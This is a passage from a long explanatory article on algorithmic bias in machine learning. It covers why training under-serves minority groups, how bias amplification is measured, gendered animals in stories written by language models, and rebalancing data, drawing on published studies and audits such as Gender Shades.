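where time means the number of steps multiplied by their size. The minority's size does not appear in the formula, so this minimum is the same for a tiny gap as for a wide one. The minority's size matters earlier, since the minimum time needed to reach the stereotypical predictor grows without limit as the minority's influence approaches zero.

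The bound describes what Bachoc and colleagues call an "unlucky" path, which passes exactly through a stereotypical predictor. The word "representative" also means less than it seems to. In the one-weight example, the minority's penalty is only 2% lower at a weight of 0.0099 than at 0. Further training would not help, because a single weight cannot suit both groups.

Real networks have many more weights and can do better. Bachoc's team trained one on two classes of images, with the rarer class making up about 3% of the sample. The stereotypical and representative predictors differed by only 0.6% of the length of the weight vector, but getting from one to the other took 469 epochs, or passes through the data. Starting from ordinary random weights, the network needed only 140 epochs to label 99% of the minority correctly. But a developer who watched only the overall accuracy would have stopped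 after 100 epochs, when the minority's penalty was still much higher.

In a larger test, the team used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and cut the number of cars from 5,000 to 50. A standard network (ResNet18) took 3.9 times as many epochs to reach 90% accuracy on cars as it took to reach 90% overall. Bachoc and colleagues call this an overcost of 292%. It was 450% for the smallest network they tried and 145% for the largest. (They describe the whole effect as bias amplification, a looser use of the term than a comparison between a model's associations and those in its data.)

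They also tested a network on census records, where high-income women made up 3% of the sample, and another on satellite images, where bluish pictures made up about 3%. The overcost was 416% for the women and 45% for the bluish pictures. The networks and tasks were different, but such a wide gap between groups with about the same share suggests that group size is not the only factor.

### Beyond the head count

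*Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical model that separates a group's size from its other properties. Each of the two groups is a cloud of points with its own centre, spread and straight-line rule for assigning labels. A single linear classifier, which also draws one straight boundary, must label the points in both groups. When the points have very many dimensions, methods from statistical physics give the classifier's accuracy on each group without training it.

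In this model, if two groups each supply half of the data but one is more spread out, the classifier is more accurate for one group than for the other. A compact group can get better results even when it supplies only 10% of the data, because a few examples are enough to show what its members are like. Sarao Mannelli's team applies this to drug trials, from which researchers often excluded women, arguing that hormonal changes made their results more variable. On this analysis, greater variability was a reason to recruit more women.

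The team also found cases in which both groups follow the same rule, so one classifier could work perfectly for both, but training does not produce it. This happens when group membership correlates with the label, and the problem is worse when data are scarce. In the earlier example, this would mean that rule C exists but training produces something closer to A.

If the groups' rules are similar, training a separate classifier for each group usually serves the smaller group worse than joint training, because its classifier can't learn from the larger group's examples. In this model, joint training helps the minority unless the whole data set is very small, even though the majority's examples dominate the average.

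Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, used a similar pair of clouds to follow the accuracy of a linear classifier throughout training. They found that the favoured group can change. In one of their cases, the larger group supplied 75% of the examples and had a variance of 0.1, while the smaller group supplied 25% and had a variance of 0.5. The lead changed twice:

- The larger group was ahead at first. It was compact and most of its members had the same label, so the classifier gained quickly by linking the whole cloud to that label.
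- The smaller group then overtook it. Its greater variance made its examples numerically larger, so each one moved the weights further. The early speed of learning is roughly proportional to the square root of the variance, which gives this group an advantage of about 2.2 to 1.
- The larger group finished ahead. What counts in the long run is a group's share multiplied by its standard deviation, which comes to 0.24 for the larger group and 0.18 for the smaller.

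Jain's team saw similar reversals in small neural networks. In one experiment, a network had to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated, and image brightness stood in for variance. A group with only 10% of the examples but much brighter images was ahead early in training and later fell behind. Anyone who tests a half-trained model for bias could therefore identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. Some methods for reducing bias have the same weakness because they use a model's early mistakes to choose which examples to emphasize.

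These results conflict with others in two places. One is the effect of a wide spread within a group, which is a handicap in Sarao Mannelli's model but can be an advantage in Jain's. The reason may be that Jain's classifier receives a new example at every step, so it never runs short of data, while Sarao Mannelli's learns from a fixed sample, which covers a varied group less well.

The experiments also conflict on when group size starts to matter. In those with rare digits and rare cars, it mattered from the beginning. When Jain and colleagues varied the sizes of two groups of CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy curves barely differed until late in training. The labels probably explain the difference. The rare cars were a class of their own, so a network could immediately lower its average penalty by never predicting "car". Jain's two groups each contained both labels in equal numbers, so ignoring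 a label would not have lowered the penalty. A shortage of women among both doctors and nurses is more like Jain's case, while a shortage of women among doctors alone is more like the cars.

### Shortcut features and blond men

A shortcut feature predicts the right answer in the training sample but not in general. The standard example involving people comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 162,770 of these photographs to tell blond hair from dark. Most of the blond people were women, and only 1,387 pictures, less than 1%, showed blond men. Gender is a useful shortcut in this sample, even though the hair is visible, because a model that called every man dark-haired would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

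The table gives the network's accuracy overall and on blond men, the group it served worst. Robust training minimizes the error of the worst-served group instead of the average error.

| Training method | All new pictures | Blond men, training pictures | Blond men, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, stopped early | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| Average error, trained to the end | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
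| Robust training, stopped early | 91.8% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

The network whose training was stopped early behaved like rule A. It still mislabelled some of its training pictures, including most of those of blond men. With full training, the network labelled nearly all the training pictures correctly, so the compromise disappeared on those pictures. But it still did worse than a coin toss on new pictures of blond men. It had probably memorised individual blond men from details of their photographs, while continuing to rely on gender for people it had not seen.

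This result complicates the advice of Bachoc and colleagues, who recommend longer training and larger networks. They measured accuracy mainly on the training data, where the fully trained CelebA network also looks nearly perfect. They also acknowledge that very large networks can learn spurious correlations.

With the robust method, the network learned to recognise blond men from only 1,387 pictures, so lack of data was not the main cause of the failure. However, the method worked only when Sagawa's team kept the network from fitting its training pictures perfectly, by stopping training early or using much stronger weight decay than usual. When they trained it to the end with ordinary settings, accuracy on new pictures of blond men was again 41.1%, because once a network makes no mistakes on its training pictures, the method has no worst-served group left to improve.

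Researchers still use CelebA to test such methods. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) used it and two other image collections, and also changed the make-up of the rare groups between training and testing. Several earlier methods then lost much of their accuracy on those groups, so a method that protects a rare group as it appears in the training sample can still fail when the group's make-up changes.

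A network often learns a shortcut before the feature that matters. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained networks on coloured digits, where each digit had its usual colour in 99% of the training pictures. Ordinary gradient descent first learns the patterns that account for the most variation between pictures, and here colour accounted for more than shape did. The networks soon recognised digits in their usual colours, but most took much longer to improve on digits in other colours. The exception was a network trained with Muon, a newer procedure that learns strong and weak patterns at more similar speeds.

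### Which assumptions fail in large models

Bachoc's theorems assume plain gradient descent, where the size of each step is proportional to the gradient. Developers of large models generally use other methods, such as Muon or the older Adam and its variant AdamW. Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry, so a weight that only a few examples pull on moves as fast as any other. This helps a minority that needs features of its own. It does not help where the groups pull the same weight in opposite directions, because the larger group still determines the sign, as in the example with 95 pulls up and five down.

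*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) derives upper bounds on how long training stays in the phase when every step favours the majority. If the minority's influence is ten times smaller, the bound is about 100 times larger for plain gradient descent but only ten times larger for idealised versions of Adam and Muon. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that Adam or Muon leaves this phase sooner on any particular problem.

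Lezane's team also trained a small GPT-2 language model and tracked its penalty on the rarest 5% of tokens (words or pieces of words). The penalty rose throughout the experiment with plain gradient descent, but with AdamW and Muon it jumped at first and then fell. On CIFAR-10 with few car images, average accuracy on cars over the first 30 iterations was 6.9 percentage points lower than on the other classes with plain gradient descent, 3.6 points lower with AdamW and 1.9 points lower with Muon.

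Newer training procedures seem to shorten the delay in learning minority groups without removing it. In preliminary tests, Bachoc and colleagues found that the extra training needed for the minority was about the same share of total training with AdamW as with gradient descent. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes a persistent gap between common and rare facts in a model trained with Adam, while a model trained with Muon learned the two more evenly.

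Another doubtful assumption is that L₁ curves in every direction around a stereotypical predictor. A network with far more weights than it needs can change many of them together with almost no effect on the majority's penalty. The least curvature, δ, is then close to zero, and the theorem requires the minority's influence to be less than an eighth of δ. Bachoc and colleagues point out that weight decay adds some curvature, but it may not be enough. If the condition fails, there is no guarantee that the stereotypical and representative predictors are close together. The network can also use these flat directions to serve the minority without increasing the majority's penalty, though the CelebA network had this freedom and still failed on new pictures.

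The exact results of Jain's and Sarao Mannelli's teams hold for linear classifiers and idealised clouds of data. Both teams found similar patterns in real images, but those experiments were small. The formulas therefore cannot predict how much worse a current commercial model will perform for a minority group.

There is better evidence that models learn common items before rare ones. In the CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 experiments, the rare items lagged behind the common ones with all three training procedures. Rule A also still has a lower average error whenever a model cannot fit all its data. This is common in practice because, as Jain and colleagues note, limited computing budgets often end training early. The CelebA result doesn't depend on the theorems, since it was measured directly on a network large enough to fit nearly every picture in its training sample.

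## When a model is more biased than its data

Bias amplification occurs when a model's outputs associate a group with an attribute more strongly than its training data do. For example, a network that labels most blond men as dark-haired exaggerates the link between men and dark hair in its training pictures. This can happen even when the data are accurate and training has gone well, because a model often has to give a single answer when it is unsure.

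### From 70% to 100%

Suppose 70% of the people in a collection of kitchen photographs are women. A program must label each person "woman" or "man", and the kitchen is the only clue. A well-trained model gives "woman" a probability of 70%, which is correct, but the program must still choose one word. If it always answers "woman", it labels 70% of the people correctly. If it answers at random, with "woman" 70% of the time and "man" 30% of the time, it labels 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% correctly on average. A program that maximizes accuracy will therefore label everyone "woman", even though only 70% of the people are women.

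Most real pictures contain more clues. If half of them show the person clearly and half show only the kitchen, the same program will label 85% of the people as women (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100%). The amplification shrinks as the pictures become more informative, and disappears if the program makes no mistakes.

Language models usually sample their words, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each word with the probability it has calculated. At a temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "woman" has a probability of 70% and the only alternative has 30%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "woman" to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. As T approaches 0, that probability approaches 100%.

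### Cooking, ovens and keyboards

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect in systems that describe photographs. One system named the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in its training pictures but 16% of those in its descriptions of new pictures.

Their measure starts with a bias score:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

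Here c(o, g) is the number of pictures that show activity o with a person of gender g. The amplification for a pair is its score in the model's predictions minus its score in the training data. For women and cooking, that is 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. Zhao's team calculated an overall figure by adding the amplifications for all pairs with a training score above one half, then dividing by the number of activities.

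Average amplification was 0.050 for 212 activities and 0.036 for a second system that recognised 66 kinds of object. Among pairs that were already very uneven in the training data, with a score above 0.7, it was higher, at 0.072 for activities and 0.081 for objects. For example, men made up 88% of the people tuning something in the training pictures and 100% in the predictions. Amplification affected only 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects.

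Guessing could account for the cooking result. By the same arithmetic as in the kitchen example, a share of 67% becomes 84% if about half the pictures give no usable clue. The system probably had to guess often, because it named both the activity and a participant correctly only about 24% of the time.

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found more direct evidence when they reanalysed the object system's predictions. The system had answered "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, although men appeared in only 71.2%. They raised the probability threshold for answering "man" until the two shares matched. Amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, with no change to the training data or the model's weights. Zhao's team had corrected the predictions with a more elaborate method, which lowered amplification only to 0.021.

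Wang and Russakovsky also found a fault in the measure. Men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the formula treats ovens as a male object. But men appeared in 71% of all the pictures, so ovens were associated with women. The system strengthened that association by predicting too few men in pictures with ovens, and the formula counted this as a reduction in bias.

Their own measure allows for how common each group is, and it separates two directions of influence:

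- From group to attribute: Δ = P(model predicts the attribute | group) − P(attribute | group)
- From attribute to group: Δ = P(model predicts the group | attribute) − P(group | attribute)

They reverse the sign of Δ for pairs that occur together less often than chance predicts, so that a positive value always means a stronger association, and then average over all pairs. In the kitchen example, the second formula gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for women, assuming women make up less than 70% of the people in the whole collection.

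Keyboards show why the direction matters. Men appeared in 70% of the pictures with keyboards, and the system predicted men in 78% of them. It also predicted keyboards in too few of the pictures of men (0.20% instead of 0.32%). The fault was therefore in how the system guessed gender, so a better keyboard detector would not have fixed it.

A low score does not guarantee fairness. *OxonFair* (2024), a toolkit for testing models, uses the absolute value of Δ because a model can get a negative score by consistently making mistakes in the opposite direction. Wang and Russakovsky also tested COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its amplification was close to zero, but its rate of false alarms differed greatly between two racial groups. The measure compares a model with its training data, so it cannot detect an injustice already in the data.

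### The same data, different learners

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues kept the skew in the data fixed and varied the training to separate the model's contribution to bias from the data's. They divided ordinary pictures of objects into two classes and inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative, to create two artificial groups. In one version, they inverted 20% of the pictures in the first class and 80% in the second, so inversion was a useful but unreliable clue to the class.

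The networks amplified this skew most strongly early in training. They first relied on inversion, which is easy to detect, and gradually learned to recognise the objects. When Hall's team swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the objects defined the groups, early training weakened the association. In another experiment, the team laid one picture over another and varied which was more visible. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class.

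Amplification also varied with network size, and was lowest in medium-sized networks and higher in smaller and larger ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks have to rely on the easiest feature, while large ones can use it alongside the right features to become more confident. Minimizing amplification took almost three times as much weight decay as maximizing accuracy, so developers may have to choose between the two.

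In the experiments without a skew, there was no link between group and class to amplify. The data therefore determined which group the network associated with which class, while the network's size and training determined how much its predictions exaggerated that link.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, study a different quantity under the same name. They compare a model trained on two groups together with two models trained on one group each:

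amplification = error gap between the groups in the joint model / error gap between the separate models

Suppose the separate models have errors of 10 and 14, a gap of 4, and the joint model has errors of 9 and 21, a gap of 12. The ratio of the gaps is 3, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification. This measures how unevenly a model performs on two groups, and it can be high even if the model associates neither group with any attribute.

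Subramonian's team derived formulas for this ratio in a simplified linear network whose size they could vary. The table gives the general pattern for groups of equal size. Regularisation here works like weight decay.

| Training | More weights than examples | Fewer weights than examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong regularisation or short training | Ratio near 1 | Ratio near 1 |
| Weak regularisation or long training | Ratio usually above 1 | Ratio usually below 1 |

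When the numbers of weights and examples are about equal, the ratio falls below 1 and then rises above it as training continues, so there may be a best time to stop. Amplification is especially strong in large models when the number of input features is close to the number of examples. These effects can occur without a minority or a shortcut feature.

Joint training can also reduce a gap between groups. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and mislabelled 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. When a network was trained on both, the gap between the colours was much smaller, because what it learned from the red digits also helped with the green ones.

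Hall's networks amplified bias most near the start of training, whereas in Subramonian's theory a large model amplifies it more as training goes on. The results do not contradict each other, since Hall's concerns associations and Subramonian's concerns errors. But a developer who stops training early to keep the error gap small could end up with a model that relies heavily on group membership.

### Talking animals

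Amplification is harder to measure when a model writes text, because there is no correct way to complete a story. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model that fills in blanks and compared the same outputs, its choices of pronouns for various occupations, with three standards. Amplification was 0.137 relative to equal numbers of "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, and −0.125 relative to American employment figures. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) calls AI bias "not merely a mirror, but an amplifier of human bias", but that claim depends on which human record the model's bias is compared with.

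In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) of the University of Washington compared models with people who had done nearly the same task. They asked six language models from 2024 and 2025 to complete a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. The prompt did not mention the animal's gender. Using seven animals, four places and several sampling temperatures, they collected 23,800 stories, then used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal.

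The human comparison comes from The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), an earlier project by Walsh and a team of data journalists. They recorded the gender of more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books and asked 1,327 people to complete the river version of the story.

| Source | Male | Female | Neutral or no pronoun | Male share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
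| Children's books | 66.1% | 31.3% | 2.6% | 68% |
| Stories by people | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 75% |
| Six models together | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 90% |
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 78% |

Male animals were about as common in the models' stories as in people's, but female animals were only a sixth as common. This slightly overstates the difference, because people wrote only about the river, while the models also wrote about other things. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, about a fifth of the share in people's stories.

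Part of the explanation is which animals the models left without a gender. People were most inclined to make birds and cats female, but in the river stories the models left 99% of birds and 89% of cats without a gender, compared with 64% and 53% in the human stories. With dogs, the models avoided gender less often than people did. This was not the only cause, because the models rarely made any other animal female either. Of 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a female bear.

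In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that AI companies train their models to be neutral in order to avoid gender bias. This is a hypothesis, because most of the companies don't disclose their training data or methods. Random sampling is a less likely cause, because changing the temperature made little difference. The variation between models is also evidence against a general rule that models amplify the bias in their data. For example, when OLMo 3 gave an animal a gender, it was male 78% of the time, close to the human rate of 75%.

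Most of the models were more skewed than readers of The Pudding and than a particular set of books. Nobody measured the skew of the models' own training text, so these results do not show that the models exceeded it. Post-training is still a plausible influence. Gadhia's team found that it made OLMo 3 write more women into stories about people with jobs, and Finkley and colleagues chose animals because they expected developers to have paid less attention to them.

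### Copied choices and borrowed judgements

A model might also acquire a preference that nobody in its data has. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this in *Mimicry Without Understanding* with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which they described as equal in value. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone who wants more money would make the same choices, so they aren't evidence of a preference for Tenits.

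The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. They accepted the fixed sum more often when it was in Tenits. When the researchers swapped the names, the preference switched to Tanas. The effect was about as strong as in a separate experiment where people accepted a smaller sum to get the favoured currency, which does imply a preference. The effect in the models weakened when the fixed sum was half the value of the lottery.

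The models were also insensitive to the quality of the evidence. They became more cautious after reading that people in an experiment had been unusually afraid of losses, and it made almost no difference whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583.

If training on text works in a similar way, a record of hospitals hiring experienced men over inexperienced women could teach a model to prefer men, even if every hospital cared only about experience. This extrapolates well beyond the experiments, which put the information in the prompt and did not involve social groups. The currency prompt also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", which encourages the mistaken conclusion. The experiments do show that a model can draw an inference its evidence doesn't support, and that correcting false statements in the evidence would not prevent this.

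Bias can also pass from models to people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) report a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. AI systems amplified biases in human judgements, and people who interacted with these systems became more biased, to a greater extent than when people interacted only with one another. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference to both the systems' amplification and the way people regard AI.

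The second cause has some separate support. According to The Debrief, a science news site, participants were less influenced when the researchers told them that the AI's judgements came from another person. Accurate systems improved people's judgements. The loop makes it harder to tell whether a bias came from the data or the algorithm. If people absorb a model's exaggeration and then write or label material for the next model, a bias that began in the first model will be in the second model's training data.

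### Is bias only a data problem?

In June 2020, a picture on Twitter showed that a program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a blurred but recognisable portrait of Barack Obama into one of a white man with blue eyes. According to Stinson, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the program had learned from mainly white faces, and that training exactly the same system on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

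Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that she was tired of this framing and that many scholars had tried to explain that dataset bias doesn't account for all the harms of machine learning. LeCun answered that he had meant this particular program and had not claimed that data were the only source of bias. The two were partly discussing different questions. LeCun was explaining why a face had come out white, but Gebru was concerned with why machine learning harms people, which also depends on what developers choose to build, test and release.

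LeCun's prediction about Senegal is plausible and fits Hall's finding that the data determine the direction of a bias. But his example also hints at amplification. The collection was "mainly" white, yet by his account the program made "everyone" look white. Like the program in the kitchen example, it had to produce one definite answer from a picture with too little information.

Stinson argues that algorithms, meaning sets of rules for particular tasks, can themselves be biased. Alphabetical order is harmless for dividing people into queues at a conference, but in 2020 school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign pupils to online classes and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait two more weeks for school. The list of names contained no errors to correct, so the bias came from the rule.

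Another of Stinson's examples is k-means, a standard method that divides points into k clusters so as to minimize the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their clusters. Suppose 95 people live along a road, 45 at kilometre 0, 45 at kilometre 10 and five at kilometre 20, and a council uses k-means to place two clinics. The total is smallest with clinics at kilometres 0 and 11, where it is 45 × 1² + 5 × 9² = 450. The five people are then 9 kilometres from a clinic, and nobody else is more than 1 kilometre away. Treating the five as a separate cluster would put the clinics at kilometres 5 and 20 and raise the total to 90 × 5² = 2,250. The data are complete and correct, and a different objective, such as minimizing the longest journey, would serve the five better.

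The data are a necessary part of the cause. The world supplied the uneven distribution of surnames and homes, and the kitchen program would not amplify anything if every photograph were clear. But the decision rule is also part of the cause, because changing it removes the amplification, as Wang and Russakovsky did without collecting new pictures.

A reasonable test for bias in the learner is to keep the data and task fixed and change something else, such as the objective, model size, training length or decision rule. If the association or the error gap changes consistently, the learner contributes to it. One comparison is not enough, because amplification can vary considerably between training runs that differ only in their random seed, as Wang and Russakovsky found.

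The comparison also has to cover all the data the model learned from. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) attributes most of the bias in ClinicalBERT, a medical language model, to the model itself, because its associations often conflicted with its corpus of medical text. But ClinicalBERT's developers started from a model already trained on other text, so some of those associations may come from that earlier training.

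A learner that passes this test is a source of statistical bias, but whether that is a fault depends on the task. Always answering "woman" gives the fewest wrong captions on the kitchen photographs, but it is a bad way to find out how many men cook, because the count is always zero. Whether the rule is also morally biased depends on how people use its answers, as with the hospitals' model.

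## Rebalancing the number of examples per group

The simplest way to change what a model learns about a group is to change how much the group counts in training. Companies that sell face-analysis software did this after an embarrassing audit in 2018, and soon reported far fewer errors. Researchers have since found in controlled tests that rebalancing often narrows the gap between groups, but that groups with equal numbers of examples can still get very unequal results.

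### Gender Shades and the second audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs that label a face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its program as Face++. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one widely used collection of test photographs and 86% of another, so high scores on them were weak evidence of accuracy on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. Women made up 45% of the new set and darker-skinned people 46%.

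In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The table gives the error rates for the group that fared worst in both audits and for lighter-skinned men.

| Program | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
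| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The second audit also covered two companies that the first had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better data, although the companies encouraged people to credit it. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded its training data, started new collections that focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed. Amazon and Kairos are not a proper control group, because there are no 2017 figures for them. The companies could also have tuned their programs to portraits like those in the audit, since *Gender Shades* explained how to reproduce the set.

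The error rate also depends on how a company counts errors. IBM tested its new version on a similar set of portraits, counting only the answers that the program gave with at least 99% confidence, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, not 17.0%.

Microsoft's program improved greatly on the same portraits in the re-audit, so its earlier errors on darker-skinned women cannot be explained by their faces being too hard to classify or the photographs being too poor.

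### Four ways to change the counts

Suppose the hospitals' sample contains 90 pictures of men and ten of women. Developers can give the two groups equal influence in four ways.

| Method | What the model trains on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting more data | 90 men and 90 women, all different | Money, time and the privacy of the people in the pictures |
| Oversampling | 90 men, and ten women repeated nine times each | Longer training and a greater risk of memorising the ten women |
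| Undersampling | Ten men and ten women | The loss of 80 pictures of men |
| Reweighting | All 100 pictures, with more weight on the women | Less stable training |

Only the first method adds information, but it can seriously compromise privacy. After the 2018 audit, IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr without giving the site's users a chance to consent. Undersampling discards information but reduces computation. When Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) dropped a random quarter of ImageNet in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, the energy needed for each pass through the data fell by 24% to 33%.

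Reweighting multiplies the penalty for each example by a weight that depends on its group:

w = N / (G × n)

Here N is the number of examples, G is the number of groups and n is the number of examples in the group. Each picture of a woman gets a weight of 100 / (2 × 10) = 5, and each picture of a man gets 100 / (2 × 90) ≈ 0.56. The weights add up to 50 for each group, so training minimizes the plain average of the two groups' error rates. In the earlier example, training would select rule B instead of rule A.

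Oversampling by exact repetition minimizes the same quantity as reweighting, but training proceeds differently. Networks usually learn from small random batches. A batch of ten from the original 100 pictures has a 33% chance of containing no women, so under reweighting the pictures of women influence the network through occasional large updates. If the developers instead draw each picture from either group with equal probability, only about one batch in 1,000 will lack women.

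Neither method makes ten pictures of women as informative as 90. If individual results vary equally in both groups, an average over the 100 weighted pictures is only as reliable as an unweighted average over 36.

The developers also have to choose what to balance. In the sample with a skewed association, women appear in 50 of the 100 pictures but are only ten of the 50 doctors. Weighting by gender alone therefore changes nothing. Weighting by the four combinations of gender and job gives each picture of a female doctor or male nurse a weight of 2.5 and every other picture a weight of 0.625, which removes the association.

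Removing it is right for town A, where half the doctors are women. In town B, where 20% are, the reweighted model would give a woman whose photograph shows nothing useful a 50% probability of being a doctor, which is 30 points too high.

### Varying the mix

Researchers can isolate the effect of group counts by varying the mix of groups and keeping everything else the same. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) did this with two public collections of chest X-rays and three types of network, varying the share of women in the training data from none to all. The networks were consistently worse at detecting disease in the under-represented sex, and a 25% share was still too low to match the results of a balanced set.

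In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with magnified photographs of moles and skin tumours. They built seven training sets of about 3,500 pictures each, in which the share of women was 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100%. Half the pictures in each set showed malignant lesions, and half the patients of each sex were over 60. The test set had equal numbers of women and men. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one.

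When the training set was 95% or 100% men, an ordinary network did much better on men than on women. When it was all women, the network did better on women, but by less. With 95% women and about 175 pictures of men, it did equally well on both, although the same number of pictures of women had not closed the gap in the 95% male set. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that networks overfit to visual cues specific to men, such as body hair, but they did not test this.

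Raumanns and colleagues repeated each condition with only five random seeds and ran no significance tests, so some of this asymmetry may be chance. The pattern also depended on the test pictures, since the results for women and men stayed closer together on a separate Italian collection, whatever the training mix. The total amount of data may matter too. They contrast their result with an earlier test of an approved skin-cancer program, which was trained on more than 150,000 pictures, mostly of men, and showed no significant difference between the sexes.

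In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) combined several public face collections into a new one, BalancedFace, designed to even out the number of images across 189 combinations of age, race and gender. They trained the same type of network separately on BalancedFace and on two older collections, UTKFace and FairFace. The table shows the share of women each network correctly labelled as female.

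| Women | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| White | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| East Asian | 88.2% | 84.5% | 81.0% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served racial groups of women fell from 19.5 points with FairFace to 8.9 with BalancedFace. Two-thirds of that reduction came from better results for Black women, and the rest from worse results for East Asian women. This comparison is less well controlled than the medical ones, because Bahiru's team split each collection into its own training and test pictures. The team therefore seems to have tested the versions on different pictures, and some of the improvement may come from easier ones.

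Wilson and colleagues studied small training sets of coloured handwritten digits. In the most skewed version, 99% of the pictures showed each digit in its usual colour. They compared subsets of 100 to 50,000 pictures that were chosen at random, reweighted by group, or balanced between usual and unusual colours. Rebalancing improved accuracy on digits whose colour was misleading, and helped more when the original skew was stronger.

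This suggests that a small, well-chosen set can be better than a larger skewed one, at least when the shortcut is known and simple. But larger balanced sets soon need more minority examples than the data contains. The standard digit collection has 60,000 training pictures, so at 99% skew only about 600 have unusual colours. A balanced subset of 10,000 would need 5,000 of them. Wilson's team filled such shortages with altered copies, so their larger balanced sets contained far fewer distinct minority examples than total minority pictures.

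### Equal counts, unequal results

*Fairness Without Labels* (Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) began with a program trained on 47,000 faces, 49.5% of them female. Despite this near-even split, the program correctly labelled 97.9% of the men and 48.6% of the women in a test set of mainly East Asian faces. Dong's team describes the training faces as Western-centric, and counting them by gender alone would not show a shortage of East Asian women.

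Their remedy, pseudo-balancing, needs new pictures but no new labels. The program first predicts the gender of each face in FairFace, a collection with similar numbers of faces from seven racial groups. The developers keep only the confident predictions, select equal numbers of predicted women and men, and retrain the program on them as if the predictions were correct. They then repeat the process.

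| Training | Men correct | Women correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 97.9% | 48.6% | 49.3 points |
| Retrained on its own guesses, without balancing | 97.4% | 54.1% | 43.2 points |
| Retrained on its own guesses, with balancing | 82.4% | 77.3% | 5.1 points |
| Retrained on the correct FairFace labels | 95.4% | 79.7% | 15.7 points |

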